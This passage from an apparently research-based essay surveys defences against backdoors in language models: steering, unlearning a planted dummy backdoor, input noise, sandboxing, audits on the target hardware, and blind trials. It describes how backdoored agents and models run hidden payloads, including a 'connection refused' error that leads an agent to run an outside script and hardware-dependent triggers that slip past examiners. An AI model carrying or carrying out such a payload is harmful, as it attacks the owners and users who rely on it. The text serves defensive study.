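Another approach, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs, which shifts them in a chosen direction. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. One direction came from a probe built on six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect its sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, so a direction that helps to detect a backdoor may not help to control it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an owner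 who doesn't know the trigger can't build one. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

More promising results come from planting a second backdoor and removing that. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first measured how a trigger changes a model's activations:

Δh = h(prompt with trigger) − h(prompt without trigger)

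The researchers averaged the change in activations that each trigger caused over 50 prompts, then compared the averages. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind, such as two fixed strings, changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). For triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. They acknowledge that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity, because all these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests.

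The defender trains the model on 200 examples in which a trigger chosen by the defender produces the payload, then on 200 in which the same trigger gets a normal answer. Unlearning this dummy backdoor also weakens the unknown one if the two rely on the same internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues report that the procedure substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models without much loss of quality. However, the defender has to know what kind of payload to expect, so someone worried about both flawed code and stolen passwords might have to repeat the procedure for each.

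Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes three other methods:

- One finds the directions in an adapter that carry the influence of a backdoor and removes them mathematically. Attack success fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent without retraining.
- Another adds extra blocks to the model during fine-tuning and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the trainer then switches off. In most tests, the success rate fell to between 0 and 10 percent.
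- The last trains several copies of the suspect on different triggers, finds the components that all the backdoors affect, suppresses them, and briefly retrains the model on ordinary tasks. It needs no clean original and no knowledge of the attacker's payload.

As with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, even a 10 percent success rate may be dangerous if the trigger appears in the model's input many times a day.

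A defender can also disrupt the trigger without changing the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input before classifying it. If the trigger is a tiny alteration to the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, slightly larger random changes will tend to hide it. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger could be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger alteration, and enough noise to hide that might make the classifier useless on honest applications.

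Customers of a closed model can add noise to their own inputs, but the other methods require access to the weights or the training process, so only the provider can apply them to its main model. The provider may have better data and more computing power for this than someone who downloads an open-weight model, but its customers can't check whether it has applied the methods, or applied them well.

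### Limiting the damage

A payload can do only what the surrounding system lets the model do. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes another test of Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, in which an altered agent was given a web server to repair. The agent worked normally for three turns. When a "connection refused" error from the server triggered the backdoor, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. The attack would probably have failed if the agent couldn't connect to unapproved addresses or had to ask a person before running new programs.

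These restrictions sit outside the model, so a customer can apply them to an agent that runs on either an open-weight or a closed model. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers, including input and output filters, limits on access and request rates, and human oversight. Owners can update these layers faster than they can retrain a model. A company running an open-weight model can also disconnect the machine from the internet, which a customer of a hosted service can't do.

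Restrictions don't help when the backdoor triggers an action the model is already allowed to take. Mada's models added an unwanted line to correct bug fixes, and any assistant allowed to write code can also write flawed code. The bank's backdoored classifier does harm only by approving loans, which is part of its job. In such cases the owner needs an independent check on the work, such as a human reviewer or a second system from a different source, though the second system may have weaknesses of its own.

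Microsoft's researchers add that companies should audit weights before deployment and monitor them for later changes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues recommend treating weights like code for these purposes, even when the company trained the model itself.

The audit should also use the machine on which the model will run, because identical weights can behave differently on different hardware. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into the coding tool Codex, which was using a model on a Mac, and the Mac's calculator opened. When they sent the same greeting to a model on an NVIDIA processor, they got only a polite reply. The two weight files had identical hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check its hardware.

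CertiK trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in which tiny differences in arithmetic between processors determined whether the model produced a request to run a command. When doubling numbers as small as 2⁻¹³⁰, for example, a Mac returned zero all 4,096 times, while an NVIDIA processor gave the correct answer every time. An examiner with an NVIDIA processor could have verified the signature, tested the right file and still missed the backdoor.

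Someone who runs an open-weight model can test it on the hardware and software they will use, with any compression already applied. A customer of a closed service tests whatever the provider is running that day, and doesn't know whether the next request will go to a different kind of machine.

### What would show that these measures are enough

A rough way to divide up the risk is

P(harm) = P(backdoor) × P(trigger arrives) × P(payload succeeds)

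where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Provenance and verified training reduce the first, and limits on the system reduce the last. Removal reduces the first if it works completely, and the last if it works only partly.

The last is the easiest to measure, because nobody needs to find a real backdoor first. A company can have its agent software replace some of the model's replies with a harmless version of an attacker's command, then see whether the restrictions stop it. The method is the same for open-weight and closed models. If 300 varied commands all failed, the true success rate for commands of that sort would probably be below 1 percent. To test code review, the company could insert known flaws into the model's code and count how many the reviewers caught.

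Methods for removing backdoors need a blind trial. One team would plant backdoors with a range of triggers and payloads, and another would try to remove them without knowing what they were. The first team would then test the repaired models with the real triggers. Iwahana and colleagues measured attack success on 99 prompts, and even if no attack succeeded on that many, the result would be compatible with a success rate of about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 triggered prompts with no payload.

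The trial should also check whether the backdoor comes back. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. A backdoor that had only been suppressed might return when the owner fine-tuned the model for a new task. The first team could test for this by fine-tuning the repaired models on unrelated data and trying the triggers again.

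To study model substitution, researchers could repeat the API-TAIL experiment with a backdoored copy of the claimed model as the substitute. I expect the test to miss it, but the experiment would be cheap, since the original cost about $30 in fees. Researchers also need to demonstrate verified training on a language model of useful size and report the cost of the proof alongside the cost of training. Even if the proof cost several times as much as the training, developers might pay for it on a small model that approves loans or controls machinery, where a backdoor could be worth a lot to an attacker.
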